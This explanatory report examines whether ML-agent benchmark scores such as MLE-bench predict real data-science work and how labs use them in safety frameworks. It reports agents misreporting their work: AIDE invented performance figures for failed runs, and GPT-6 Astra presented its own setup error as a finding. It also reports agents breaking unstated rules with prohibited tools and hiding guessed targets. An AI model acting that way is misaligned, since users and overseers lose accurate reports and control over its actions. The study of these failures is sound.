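The newer models include GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. "Setting explained" means the prompt described in plain language how the intervention affects outcomes and when people would use the predictions, without naming a method. As with the hospital predictions in LeakBench, current models act on a relevant fact once someone states it. Zhang and Coston suspect that the job-training score is high without a hint because researchers have used that data to study this same problem for decades.

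In 57% of the child-welfare responses without a hint, the newer models mentioned the problem in the explanation but did not correct for it in the code. Most of these responses warned that the predictions did not describe what would happen without intervention. A careful reader would notice this warning, but people may not push back much on an agent's choices. Zhang and Coston cite a study by Herdağdelen and colleagues in which expert analysts followed their agent's randomly assigned preference in 86% of choices, such as those about outcome measures and comparison methods.

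### Choosing a metric

Suppose the company has settled on its target and has money for 2,000 calls a month at $10 each. One call in five to a would-be leaver succeeds, and each customer kept is worth $300. It has 100,000 customers, of whom 2,000 are about to leave, and two models to choose from:

| Invented results | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| AUC over all customers | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Leavers among the 2,000 called | 600 (30%) | 800 (40%) |
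| Customers kept | 120 | 160 |
| Value of customers kept | $36,000 | $48,000 |
| Cost of calls | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Profit | $16,000 | $28,000 |

Model A ranks the whole customer base much better. It puts all the leavers it misses in the upper half of the remaining customers, while model B scatters its own at random. The company won't call any of these remaining customers, so ranking them better earns it nothing. Model A would easily win a competition scored by AUC, but using it would earn the company $12,000 a month less than using model B.

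If a share *p* of the people called are about to leave, the average profit per call is

0.2 × $300 × *p* − $10 = $60*p* − $10

The calls break even when *p* is one in six, or about 17%. Only 8% of the top 2,000 from the earlier model without the cancellation code are leavers, so calling them would lose $10,400 a month at these prices. Whether the model is worth using depends on these costs, which no accuracy metric includes.

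Researchers have built metrics for this situation. *Profit Driven Decision Trees for Churn Prediction* (2017) recommends choosing a model by its expected maximum profit, which also gives the best share of customers to contact. *e-Profits* (Manzoor, 2025) estimates each customer's value and chance of retention individually. On two telecom datasets, it ranked six types of model differently from AUC and another standard metric.

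The profit calculation above can mislead too, because it assumes that a call would persuade one in five would-be leavers to stay, whoever they are. Suppose 60% of customers in one group are about to leave, and a call would persuade one in 20 of those to stay. In a second group, 30% are about to leave, and a call would persuade one in three. Each call to the first group would lose $1, and each call to the second would earn $20. The company would then do better to predict how much a call reduces a customer's chance of leaving than to predict the chance itself, which means going back and changing the model's target.

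### Missing, ambiguous and conflicting requirements

A requirement is missing if nobody has stated it, for example if the manager forgets to say that the call centre can make only 2,000 calls a month. A requirement is ambiguous if its wording has several reasonable readings, as "leave" does. Asking the manager usually settles either problem. Requirements conflict if the company can't fully meet all of them, however clearly it states them. Asking then only reveals the conflict, and someone with authority has to decide what to give up.

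Accuracy can conflict with the company's other goals. A combination of ten models may identify more of the customers who will leave, but it may take too long to answer while a customer is looking at the cancellation page, and it may cost more to run than it earns. Recordings of service calls might show which customers are angry, but customers may not have agreed to that use. With the most profitable list, nearly all the discounts might go to younger customers. The staff who make the calls may want to know why someone is on the list, which is easier to explain with a simple formula than with ten models.

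A common solution is to turn all but one of the requirements into limits, for example by maximising profit among models that answer within 0.2 seconds and don't use recordings. An agent then has a single score to improve again. But someone has to choose the limits, and a sensible choice depends on how much profit each one costs. If the 0.2-second limit costs $500 a month, the manager will probably keep it. If it costs $10,000 a month, an email the next morning may be better. Nobody knows the amount until someone has built a few models, so the requirements often have to change during the work.

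Formal methods for planning such projects don't help much with this. According to *From Business Problems to AI Solutions* (2026), most list constraints such as fairness, explainability and speed without specifying how these should restrict the choice of algorithm.

*Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?* (Richter, Stoyanovich and Schelter, 2026) tested two agents, AIDE and Amazon's MLZero, on a task with competing goals. The agents had to build a model that recognises skin cancer in photographs, and some instructions also asked them to make it work equally well on light and dark skin. MLE-bench could not have tested this. One of its 14 medical tasks is on skin cancer, but the dataset doesn't record skin tone.

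The wording of the instructions changed what the agents did but not how fair the results were. When the prompt contained only an instruction to be fair, none of AIDE's seven programs measured fairness. When the prompt defined fairness as a small gap in AUC between light and dark skin, three of seven measured the gap and tried to reduce it. When the prompt also included suggested methods, all seven did, mostly by giving more weight to under-represented skin tones. Still, accuracy on the darkest skin often stayed close to chance. Programs written by experts were more accurate and fairer.

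This experiment used two older models, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, and gave each agent only 20 steps. Stronger agents might do much better. Still, the experiment shows that a program can include a standard fairness method without improving fairness, so a fairness requirement needs its own measurement.

### Do agents ask, or guess?

In *Ambig-DS*, Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues (2026) removed one essential piece of information from well-specified data-science tasks. In 51 tasks from DSBench, they made the target column ambiguous. For example, one bike-rental task originally asks the agent to predict the column "count". They renamed this column "val_1", added a made-up column "val_2" with the same distribution of values, and asked the agent to "predict value". Nothing in the files reliably shows which column is meant.

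Each agent worked on the original task, on the ambiguous one, and on the ambiguous one with permission to ask a single question before modelling. The scores run from 0 to 1:

| Model | Original | Ambiguous | Ambiguous, one question allowed | Wrong target when it could not ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 47% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 59% |
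| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 39% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 63% |

An agent that chose at random would pick the wrong column half the time, so the error rates alone are weak evidence about the agents' judgement. More worryingly, at most 4% of their final answers flagged the guess in a way the user could act on, even though the agents sometimes acknowledged the ambiguity in their working notes. When the guess was wrong, the user would have received a working model with a good validation score for the wrong column.

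Stoisser and colleagues instead removed the metric from 61 MLE-bench tasks. Scores fell less, by 0.04 to 0.09. GPT-5.4 still built a model suited to the hidden metric in 72% of the tasks, perhaps because many task types have an obvious metric, or because it recognised the competition. When agents failed, some had optimised a different metric, and others had done no real modelling and submitted something like a constant prediction.

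A truthful answer to one question recovered much of the lost performance, but the agents were bad at knowing when to ask. When the prompt encouraged questions, they asked many about tasks that were already clear. Most of Claude Haiku 4.5's questions on clear DSBench tasks were about style. When the prompt discouraged questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked about the target in 94% of the tasks where it was ambiguous and in none of the clear ones, but GPT-5.4 never asked about a missing metric. Under either prompt, no model managed both to ask when it needed to and to avoid unnecessary questions across both sets of tasks.

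Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, separated missing from ambiguous information in 48 general computer tasks, such as setting directory permissions or writing a report from access logs. They ran five models in four scaffolds and counted a run as a success only if the agent finished the task and obeyed every rule in the full instructions. With those instructions, agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs. The table shows what happened when one kind of information was unclear:

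| Information affected | Ambiguous | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| The goal | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| Context, such as which data source to use | 27.8% | 19.4% |
| Rules about what the agent may do | 33.7% | 0.0% |

With the rules missing, agents still finished the task in 77.5% of runs, but all of those runs broke a rule. This is partly a result of the design, since an agent can't deliberately obey a rule it has never seen, and the tasks included tempting tools that the rules prohibited. The agents could have asked for permission but rarely did. Huang and colleagues estimate that full answers to the questions agents did ask would have raised success by 24 points when the goal was missing but by only 3 when the rules were. Agents are more likely to notice a missing goal than missing rules.

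The telephone company's agent is therefore likely to use the recordings if they are in the folder and nobody has told it about the restriction on them. Both experiments used models older than the best ones of late 2026, so the exact rates may have changed. Until someone tests newer agents in the same way, it is safer to state the target, metric and limits in the request and to tell the agent to list all its assumptions.

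### Which stages of the work agents cover

Rahman, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Based Data Science Agents*, reviewed 45 agents from papers published between 2023 and 2025 and sorted them by the stages of work they support. An agent can cover several stages, and four of the 45 fit none of them. Counting the entries in their main table gives these totals:

| Stage of work | Agents |
|---|---|
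| Understanding the business goal and obtaining data | 6 |
| Exploring data and drawing charts | 38 |
| Creating features for a model | 19 |
| Building and choosing models | 17 |
| Explaining results | 6 |
| Putting a model into use and monitoring it | 1 |

The agent in the last row is DS-Agent, but according to the survey's text, AutoML-Agent also prepares models for use. None of the 45 agents had shown that it could keep a model up to date by detecting changes in the data and retraining. Few agents cover the first stage either, and vague goals make that stage harder. In a benchmark on business data, AgentPoirot recovered about 60% of the expected findings with a well-specified goal and about 40% with a vague one.

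The survey describes what developers built and demonstrated, so it is a poor guide to what today's models can do. A strong coding agent, for example, can write a monitoring script in minutes. But the counts show where researchers have put their effort, and so where there is the least evidence about agents' reliability. Rahman and colleagues note a similar gap in benchmarks, most of which test isolated tasks.

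### What happens after a submission

On MLE-bench, the work ends with a file of predictions. At the telephone company, a file like that would cover only one month. The following month, someone has to extract new data, compute every feature exactly as before, run the model and send the list to the call centre. If the billing department renames a tariff, the program may crash or, worse, keep running and treat thousands of customers as having no tariff.

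*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), by Sculley and colleagues at Google, is the classic account of this work. Technical debt is a programmers' term for shortcuts that save time now but make later changes slower and more expensive. Sculley and colleagues pointed out that machine-learning code is only a small part of a working system, which needs much more code to collect and check data, deliver predictions and monitor results. The parts of a model also depend on one another, so changing one input can alter the effect of all the others.

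Sculley and colleagues warned against inputs that add complexity for a tiny gain in accuracy, because each one is another thing that can break. An agent trying to win a medal has good reason to add them, since a small gain can lift it over the threshold and the grading doesn't measure how hard the code is to read, test or change. Anyone who wants to use the agent's code should check how much accuracy a simpler version would lose.

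Even a well-coded model can start to fail after delivery because customers change. Suppose a competitor launches a cheap tariff in October, and people start to leave for reasons that weren't in the model's training data. The share of leavers among those called drops from 40% to 15%, which turns the monthly profit of $28,000 into a loss of $2,000. The company can't measure this drop directly until the 60 days are over, so until then it can only watch for indirect signs, such as a sudden change in the customers' data or in the model's predictions. Some developers now give part of this monitoring to agents. *Feature Engineering for Agents* (2025) describes a system in which a language model interprets the output of monitoring tools, and an agent that finds a large change can trigger another to study its effects.

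The company can retrain the model, but its calls have affected the records. A customer who stayed after a call may have stayed because of it, so a model retrained on everyone would underestimate the risk for the people whom calls help. The company can avoid this by choosing 200 of the 2,000 highest-ranked customers at random each month and not calling them. Before October, about 40% of that group would have left, compared with 32% of those called, and the difference estimates the effect of the calls. One month's figures would be rough because the group is small. The group also provides retraining data unaffected by calls, but leaving these customers uncalled loses about $2,800 a month in profit. An agent could run all of this, but managers have to agree to lose some customers whom a call would have kept.

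### The case for fixed metrics

MLE-bench settles the target and metric in advance mainly because a program can then grade 225 attempts cheaply and in the same way for every agent. If each agent chose its own target, one might predict closed accounts and another cancelled lines, and their scores would not be comparable. Experts could judge whether each choice was sensible, but they would be expensive and would sometimes disagree. Testing maintenance properly would also require waiting for months or simulating that time.

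Benchmarks with vague tasks face the same problem. *ConDABench* (Dutta, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about how ratings relate to budgets in low-budget horror films. The answer depends on what counts as low-budget. An agent that sensibly asks can do everything right and still fail if the benchmark's simulated user names a different limit from the one used for the official answer. To prevent this, *ConDABench* uses code that reproduces the official answer and has the simulated user reply from that code, which sets the limit at $1,000,000. The benchmark therefore still relies on a fixed answer, even though the conversation is open. *Ambig-DS* likewise grades with the original metric and only hides it from the agent.

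*OR-License* (2026), a benchmark for planning and optimisation problems, lets agents ask a simulated business contact up to 200 questions and then checks the finished files automatically. Benchmarks like this can test whether an agent finds out what a client wants, as long as that is settled beforehand, but not whether it helps a client who hasn't decided yet.

Fixed metrics also protect against convincing but false reports. In their skin-cancer experiment, Richter and colleagues found that a fault in AIDE had kept some runs from executing any program successfully, yet the agent still wrote final reports on those runs with invented performance figures. Someone reading only the reports could have believed them, but a grader that requires a file of predictions would have given those runs no credit.

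## How agents perform on tests closer to working practice

MLE-bench scores agents with fixed metrics, so it can't show by itself whether an agent that wins medals could also do work that has no metric yet. In 2024, Chan and colleagues expected that a model able to solve a large fraction of the benchmark could probably also do many open-ended machine-learning tasks, but no agent was then good enough to check this. Several agents now are, and researchers have tested AI systems on work that is less like Kaggle.

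The claim covers only models that solve a large fraction of the benchmark. An agent that wins medals in a third of the competitions and then fails at a hospital's problem is weak evidence against the claim. An agent with a medal rate of 60% or more that fails at most open-ended tasks would be strong evidence. Many of the lowest published scores on other tests come from agents that never reached a 60% medal rate.

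### Newer Kaggle competitions

The test closest to MLE-bench is a different set of Kaggle competitions. *DSGym* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 54 difficult ones under the name DSPredict-Hard. The oldest dates from 2017 and several are from 2024 and 2025. All of them still accept submissions, so Kaggle can score an agent's predictions, whereas OpenAI had to build new test sets for MLE-bench. As in MLE-bench, the competition organisers supplied the question, the data and the metric.

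Nie and colleagues ran a dozen models and settings in one simple agent, which writes code, reads the output and continues. The best, GPT-5.1 with high reasoning effort, won medals in 22.7% of the MLE-bench Lite competitions but only 4.8% of those in DSPredict-Hard, where it beat the median human entry 14.3% of the time. No other model won medals in more than 2.4% of the hard competitions.

Part of that drop is unsurprising because Lite contains the least complex competitions in MLE-bench. The newer competitions may also be less familiar to the models. Nie and colleagues mainly blame simplicity bias, their term for the agents' tendency to stop at the first program that ran. Some agents predicted a median value for every case instead of training a model on the images.

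These results are weak evidence of how agents built to keep searching for better solutions would perform. With GPT-5, Nie and colleagues' simple agent won medals in 9.1% of the Lite competitions, while R&D-Agent, a scaffold that repeatedly revises its programs, won them in 68.2%. A search agent might therefore also do far better on DSPredict-Hard.

### Medical imaging challenges

In *ReX-MLE*, Kenia, Zhang and Rajpurkar (2025) tested three search agents, AIDE, ML-Master and R&D-Agent, on 20 challenges from Grand Challenge, a website that hosts medical-imaging competitions. They prepared the challenges in the same way as MLE-bench tasks and gave the agents labelled scans, a description, a sample submission and a program that computes the metric. Each agent used GPT-5 and ran for 24 hours per challenge on H100 GPUs.

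Eleven of the challenges involve segmentation, which means marking the exact region of a scan that shows something, such as a tumour. The usual metric is the Dice score,

Dice = 2|*A* ∩ *B*| / (|*A*| + |*B*|)

where *A* is the set of points the model marked and *B* is the set that experts marked. If each set has 100 points and they share 4, the Dice score is 0.04. AIDE got this score for finding stroke damage, and the best human team got 0.79. The table shows four of the challenges, with higher scores better in each:

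| Challenge | AIDE | ML-Master | R&D-Agent | Best human team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlining stroke damage in MRI scans | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.79 |
| Finding abnormal teeth in X-rays | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.40 |
| Locating a ring of brain arteries in CT scans | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Rating the quality of CT images | 2.62 | 2.50 | 2.66 | 2.74 |

Across all 20 challenges, the average percentile was 9.05 for AIDE, 4.53 for ML-Master and 12.15 for R&D-Agent. Of the 60 results, 32 were in the 0th percentile and three more had no valid submission.

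These percentiles are easy to misread, because Kenia and colleagues compared the agents only with the top ten human entries in each challenge. For an average rank *r* against *n* human entries, the percentile is

1 − (*r* − 1)/*n*

An agent that came 11th out of 200 teams on every metric would therefore be in the 0th percentile but would earn a silver medal under MLE-bench's rules, so the percentiles can't be compared with medal rates. The raw scores still show that the agents did badly, since a Dice score of 0.04 is useless to a doctor.

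The agents also struggled with medical images within MLE-bench, where Kenia and colleagues ran them on 11 medical competitions. All three scored very well at detecting cancer in small tissue images, and AIDE and ML-Master passed the human gold standard. But in the kidney-tissue competition, where gold is a Dice score of about 0.95, the best agent reached 0.13. An overall medal rate can hide failures like this, so someone interested in medical scans should check an agent's results on those competitions separately.

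Lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain the failures. In 10 of the 11 competitions, Kenia and colleagues repeated the runs after giving the agents the winning team's description of its method, but not its code. Across 30 comparisons with the three agents, results improved in 9, worsened in 16 and stayed the same in 5. The agents apparently couldn't turn a good plan into a working program for large three-dimensional scans. They also typically used only 10 to 20% of the GPU's memory.

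Kenia and colleagues then gave the agents 72 hours on four of the challenges. R&D-Agent's average percentile on those four rose from 25 to 33, and ML-Master's rose from 0 to 14.5, but AIDE's fell from 16.5 to 6. With one run each, much of the change could be due to chance.

Changing the model sometimes made a much bigger difference. On the stroke challenge, ML-Master's Dice score was 0.00 with GPT-5, 0.46 with Gemini 3 Pro and 0.65 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. This improvement matters more than Kenia and colleagues suggest. They call such effects secondary because even 0.65 reached only the 25th percentile, but a program that finds most of the damage is far more useful than one that finds none. On the CT quality challenge, however, Claude did worse than GPT-5 in AIDE and produced no valid result in ML-Master.

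All of these models date from the second half of 2025. The work Kenia and colleagues presented at a medical-imaging conference in July 2026 still covered the same three agents and model families. The results are therefore a poor guide to the agents of late 2026, especially since R&D-Agent, which did best of the three on MLE-bench, had a medal rate of only 35.1%.

### Questions from published biology

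Scientists often need to answer a question about a dataset rather than predict a column. To test this, Nie and colleagues wrote 90 bioinformatics tasks, called DSBio, based on eight published papers and their data. Some tasks involve reproducing a finding from a paper, and others are follow-up analyses that experts designed. A task was included only if a second expert independently reached the same answer. Answers must match exactly, with a small tolerance for numbers.

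The best model, Kimi K2, answered 43.3% of the questions correctly, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 42.2%. Nie and colleagues reviewed 50 failed attempts from each of four models and attributed 85 to 96% of them to poor understanding of the biology. The agents misread what a question meant in its biological context, or wrote their own version of a complicated method when a standard library already had it. On general data questions, the agents' mistakes were mostly in statistics and planning.

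OpenAI's models improved little between generations on these tasks. GPT-4o scored 33.3%, GPT-5 32.2% and GPT-5.1 38.9%. With 90 tasks, the standard error is about 5 points, so even the largest of these differences could be due to chance.

Nie and colleagues also found that models can answer many questions in existing data-science benchmarks without opening the data. When they withheld the files for QRData, a set of statistics questions, scores fell by only about 40% on average. They dropped any question from the older benchmarks that at least three of five models could answer without the files. MLE-bench is much less vulnerable to this problem because an agent has to predict a value for every test example.

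The experts had still made many decisions for the agent. Each question has one correct answer and the folder contains the files needed to find it, whereas a biologist starting a project can't be sure of either.

### Whole workflows on a desktop computer

*DSAgentBench* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a wider range of steps, from finding and loading data to making charts and reports. The agent works on an ordinary Linux desktop, where it sees screenshots and uses a mouse and keyboard to operate a code editor, notebooks and a browser. Four experts spent about 400 hours writing the 275 tasks, each with a program that checks the final output. More than half the tasks have several stages, and 43% are mainly about exploring data.

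Of the 15 models tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, completing 56.7% of the tasks. Every open model completed less than 1%. The open models probably had more trouble with the desktop than with data analysis, since they did about as well as closed models on DSBio, where the agent only had to write code. This result is therefore of little use to a company whose agent can run code directly.

The tasks cover more stages than a Kaggle competition but leave the agent few decisions. In one, the agent gets data on mobile phones and must compute an "efficiency ratio" (battery power times talk time, divided by weight). It then draws a bar chart of the average ratio for each group of phones and names the top group in a set format. The task specifies the formula, the groups and the chart, so the agent carries out an analysis that someone else designed, as in the business tasks in AgenticDataBench.

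Rahman and colleagues also drew on Kaggle, despite the desktop setting of their tasks. They based their list of task types partly on 100 highly ranked Kaggle notebooks, and about 30% of the tasks use Kaggle data.

### Epoch AI's own work

The research group Epoch AI tested models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as planning research projects, running pilot experiments and designing graphics. The models had to gather context and use tools, and Epoch judged the results by the standards it applies to its employees. Each task has a rubric listing the requirements the work must meet, and only a score of 100% means that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

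In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026), the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each averaged 65%. The paper warns that this doesn't mean the work is 65% automated, because the models may have met the easier requirements and missed the hard ones. If an employee had submitted any of these pieces of work, Hong and colleagues would have rejected it or sent it back for revision.

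A person still has to check an agent's work, as one failure shows. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. The code ran, but the agent reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do, when its own setup had caused them. MLE-bench's graders don't check for this kind of error, although a bad enough one would lower the score.

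The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgement. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's charts but made a cluttered graphic, while one of Epoch's designers made a simple one.

Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Two Claude models matched a contractor's work on one task, analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempt and struggled to identify the most important findings.

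The models also preferred their own work to better work by people. This weakness matters less on MLE-bench, where an agent can check its program against a validation score, than in choosing between two research plans, where the agent has no such score.

No model passed any task partly because of how Epoch chose the tasks. Before the October results, Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch now automates part of that work. If Epoch removes each task that models learn to do, the remaining ones will always look too hard for models. The tasks also come from a single organisation whose staff mostly do research and writing, so a model that fails at Epoch's graphics could still be useful to an insurer.

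### Research tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI has published figures for the kind of work that MLE-bench was meant to help predict. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report from November, estimates how often agents finish tasks from the company's own researchers without human help. The success rates below are from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026):

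| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depends heavily on the type of task. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded in an estimated 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users.

The tasks are real, but they are not a fixed set. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the doubling may not be entirely due to better agents. Suppose agents always complete 80% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones. If the share of easy tasks rose from 19% to 51%, overall success would rise from 23% to 46% even though the agents had not improved. Researchers may also trust agents with harder work as they get better, in which case the overall rate would understate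 the improvement.

Researchers also decide what to delegate, which removes much of the uncertainty about the goal. In an earlier report, from September, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", by which it meant a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

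According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the researchers interviewed complained about the agents' research judgement and about "AI slop". They said people had come up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but that OpenAI's agent Codex had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of the team's staff for three months of access to the best agents. So the agents are evidently very useful, even though they fail at half of the two-to-four-hour tasks.

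### Do MLE-bench rankings carry over?

If medals measure a general skill, agents that rank higher on MLE-bench should also tend to rank higher elsewhere. Nie and colleagues provide the best data on this because they ran the same models in the same agent on several tests. The table shows six of their models:

| Model | Medals on Lite (%) | Above the human median on DSPredict-Hard (%) | Correct on DSBio (%) |
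|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning effort | 22.7 | 14.3 | 38.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22.7 | 4.8 | 42.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 13.6 | 7.1 | 40.0 |
| Kimi K2 | 13.6 | 0.0 | 43.3 |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning effort | 9.1 | 2.4 | 32.2 |
| Qwen3 235B | 4.5 | 2.4 | 38.9 |

A rank correlation measures how similar two orderings are, on a scale from 1 (identical) through 0 (unrelated) to −1 (reversed). Across the eleven models and settings with results on all three tests, the rank correlation between Lite medals and each of the other two columns is about 0.7. It falls to about 0.5 without two very small models that do badly at everything. With so few models, a correlation of that size could easily be chance. Lite medals separate very weak models from strong ones, but they are a poor guide to which strong model will be better at biology.

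R&D-Agent ranked first of the three scaffolds on both MLE-bench and ReX-MLE. ML-Master beat AIDE on MLE-bench, but AIDE did better on ReX-MLE's medical challenges. The three agents used different models on MLE-bench but all used GPT-5 on ReX-MLE, so this is at best a comparison of scaffolds.

The other tests and MLE-bench do not use a common set of agents. On DSAgentBench the models work through a desktop, Epoch AI tested its own choice of recent models, and OpenAI reports on its internal agents as a group. None of these tests included Praxist, ScienceFlow or MLEvolve, so they can't show whether an agent with an 80% medal rate is better at open-ended work than one with a 60% rate.

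Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's index of many benchmarks, but they were 17 points apart on its work tasks in the November results. Two agents with the same medal rate could differ just as much on such work.

### A lasting gap or a closing one

The gap between benchmarks and work is likely to last. Agents have no quick, reliable score to guide a search for a better research plan or chart. In the medical challenges, even the winners' own methods didn't reliably help. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% at Epoch, the same as GPT-6 Astra a month earlier. In experiments on clarifying questions, agents often guessed at a missing goal when they should have asked.

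The evidence that the gap is closing comes mostly from newer models. In February 2026, Epoch researcher Anson Ho tried to automate his own job, and the AI failed every task. By October, Epoch had handed over part of one task, and between the October and November reports the best Claude model's average rose from 65% to 82%. That is a large rise, though changes in the tasks or the grading may explain part of it. OpenAI's figures also rose for both lengths of task. At Anthropic, according to The Rundown AI, Claude led 26% of AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and the estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

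The two readings are compatible if they apply to different parts of the work. Agents are improving quickly at tasks that a person has chosen and described, including long ones outside Kaggle. There is much less evidence that they are improving at choosing the task, noticing that an experiment is invalid, or recognising which of two results matters. The independent evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models are improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Rundown AI notes that such gains may not carry over to research with less clear goals.

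On this evidence, Chan and colleagues' claim was about right if "open-ended" means that the agent has to work out how to reach a goal that someone else has set. The newer models that OpenAI and Epoch tested complete many tasks of that kind. They could almost certainly solve a large fraction of MLE-bench too, since Claude Opus 4.8 already won medals in most of its competitions with a general coding agent. The claim is much less secure if "open-ended" also means deciding what the goal should be. Epoch's results come closest to testing that, and they show models producing useful drafts that a person still had to correct.

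A more direct test would be to run agents with MLE-bench medal rates of 70 or 80% on the 20 challenges from Kenia and colleagues. The challenges follow MLE-bench's format, and the code for preparing and grading them has been released. At 24 hours per challenge on one GPU, a full run would take only 480 GPU-hours, slightly less than one seed of Lite. If these agents still got Dice scores near zero, a high medal rate would not even be good evidence of skill at other competitions. If they came close to the winning teams, the failures of 2025 would look like a limit of the agents tested then, though the harder problem of work without a metric would remain.

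## Using a score in a decision

A laboratory has to judge whether a new model could speed up AI research dangerously, and its serious mistake would be to underestimate the model. An organisation deciding whether to give its data work to an agent is more likely to lose money by overestimating the agent.

### MLE-bench in safety frameworks

A safety framework is a company's policy on which dangerous abilities to test for and what to do when a model has them. Chan and colleagues proposed MLE-bench for three such frameworks: OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. OpenAI has since reported the benchmark in several of its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models.

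A medal rate on OpenAI's 30-competition subset of MLE-bench is not comparable with one on the full 75. OpenAI tested o1 on all 75 competitions in December 2024, with 24 hours for each and up to 100 hours in some experiments. A year later, it tested GPT-5.2-Codex on only 30. OpenAI describes these 30, in its April 2026 card for GPT-5.5, as the most interesting and diverse of the tasks under 50 GB and ten hours. If the ten hours refer to an engineer's working time, as in the complexity ratings, the subset leaves out the 15 most complex competitions. Success still means at least a bronze medal. OpenAI shows the scores in a chart and says only that GPT-5.5 outperformed GPT-5.4 Thinking.

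OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card* was the first under version 2 of the framework, which tracks "AI Self-improvement" as a category of risk. A model reaches the "High" level if it performs like a strong mid-career research engineer. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that o3 and o4-mini did not reach that level.

OpenAI switched to MLE-Bench Revised with GPT-5.6 in July 2026. This 72-problem version keeps the most informative of the original tasks and replaces the rest with problems released in 2025 and 2026, such as an Arc Institute challenge on predicting how cells behave. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) uses the same version.

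The scoring is also new. OpenAI first runs a system that uses a lot of computing power to produce a range of good solutions to each problem. The tested model then works without that system, and its score is the percentage of those solutions it beats. This score has no fixed relation to human results or medals. Two models' scores are comparable only if OpenAI ranked both against the same solutions.

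In the revised version, the model may also submit up to three times and see its test score each time. This feedback would make a medal rate on the original benchmark misleading, but here the rule is announced and applies to every model, so it distorts comparisons between them less. OpenAI describes the revised version as closer to saturation than the original (models are nearer the top of the scale) but also more informative.

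MLE-Bench Revised is now one of five tests of self-improvement. The other four are closer to the work of a company that builds language models:

| Test | What the model has to do | How OpenAI scores it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Find and fix 41 real bugs from OpenAI's experiments | Performance on the 41 bugs |
| KernelGen 1P | Write fast low-level programs for OpenAI's own hardware | Correctness and speed |
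| NanoGPT | Train a small language model to a set quality in less time | Share of the baseline training time saved |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve an open model in five hours on one GPU | Share of the gap to a professionally tuned version closed |

### When a low score is misleading

A laboratory that wants to rule out a dangerous ability needs to know the best the model can do. GPT-4o won more than ten times as many medals with the AIDE scaffold as with MLAB, and customers can build better scaffolds after release. A low score is therefore reassuring only if the laboratory has tried hard to raise it.

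The laboratory also has to test the right version of the model. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee who explained that o1's MLE-bench scores came from an earlier checkpoint, a version saved before training ended. This version followed instructions less well than the released one. That probably mattered on MLE-bench, where many early attempts failed because the agent didn't produce a valid file.

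Faults in the test can also lower a score. Through GPT-5.5, OpenAI also used a set of 20 problems that had each delayed a major project by at least a day. The best of the three models in the GPT-5.5 card solved 5.8%. OpenAI later dropped the test, partly because a review found that some problems were impossible to solve under the test conditions. The 5.8% is therefore weak evidence that the models lacked the skill.

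### What a high score leaves open

Du and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 wins medals in about 70% of the Lite competitions. But its median score on the 41 debugging tasks was only 50.5%, and it was less reliable on the bugs that had taken researchers longest. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 78.05%, equivalent to 32 of the 41 tasks, still below the level that OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability.

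Even an agent that did machine-learning engineering perfectly would not automate research. Suppose researchers spend 40% of their time on this engineering. If agents did it all instantly and nothing else changed, the other 60% of the work would remain, so research would go about 1.7 times as fast (1/0.6). A medal rate doesn't show the real speedup, which could be larger if automated engineering let researchers test many more ideas, or smaller if they were already waiting for computing power.

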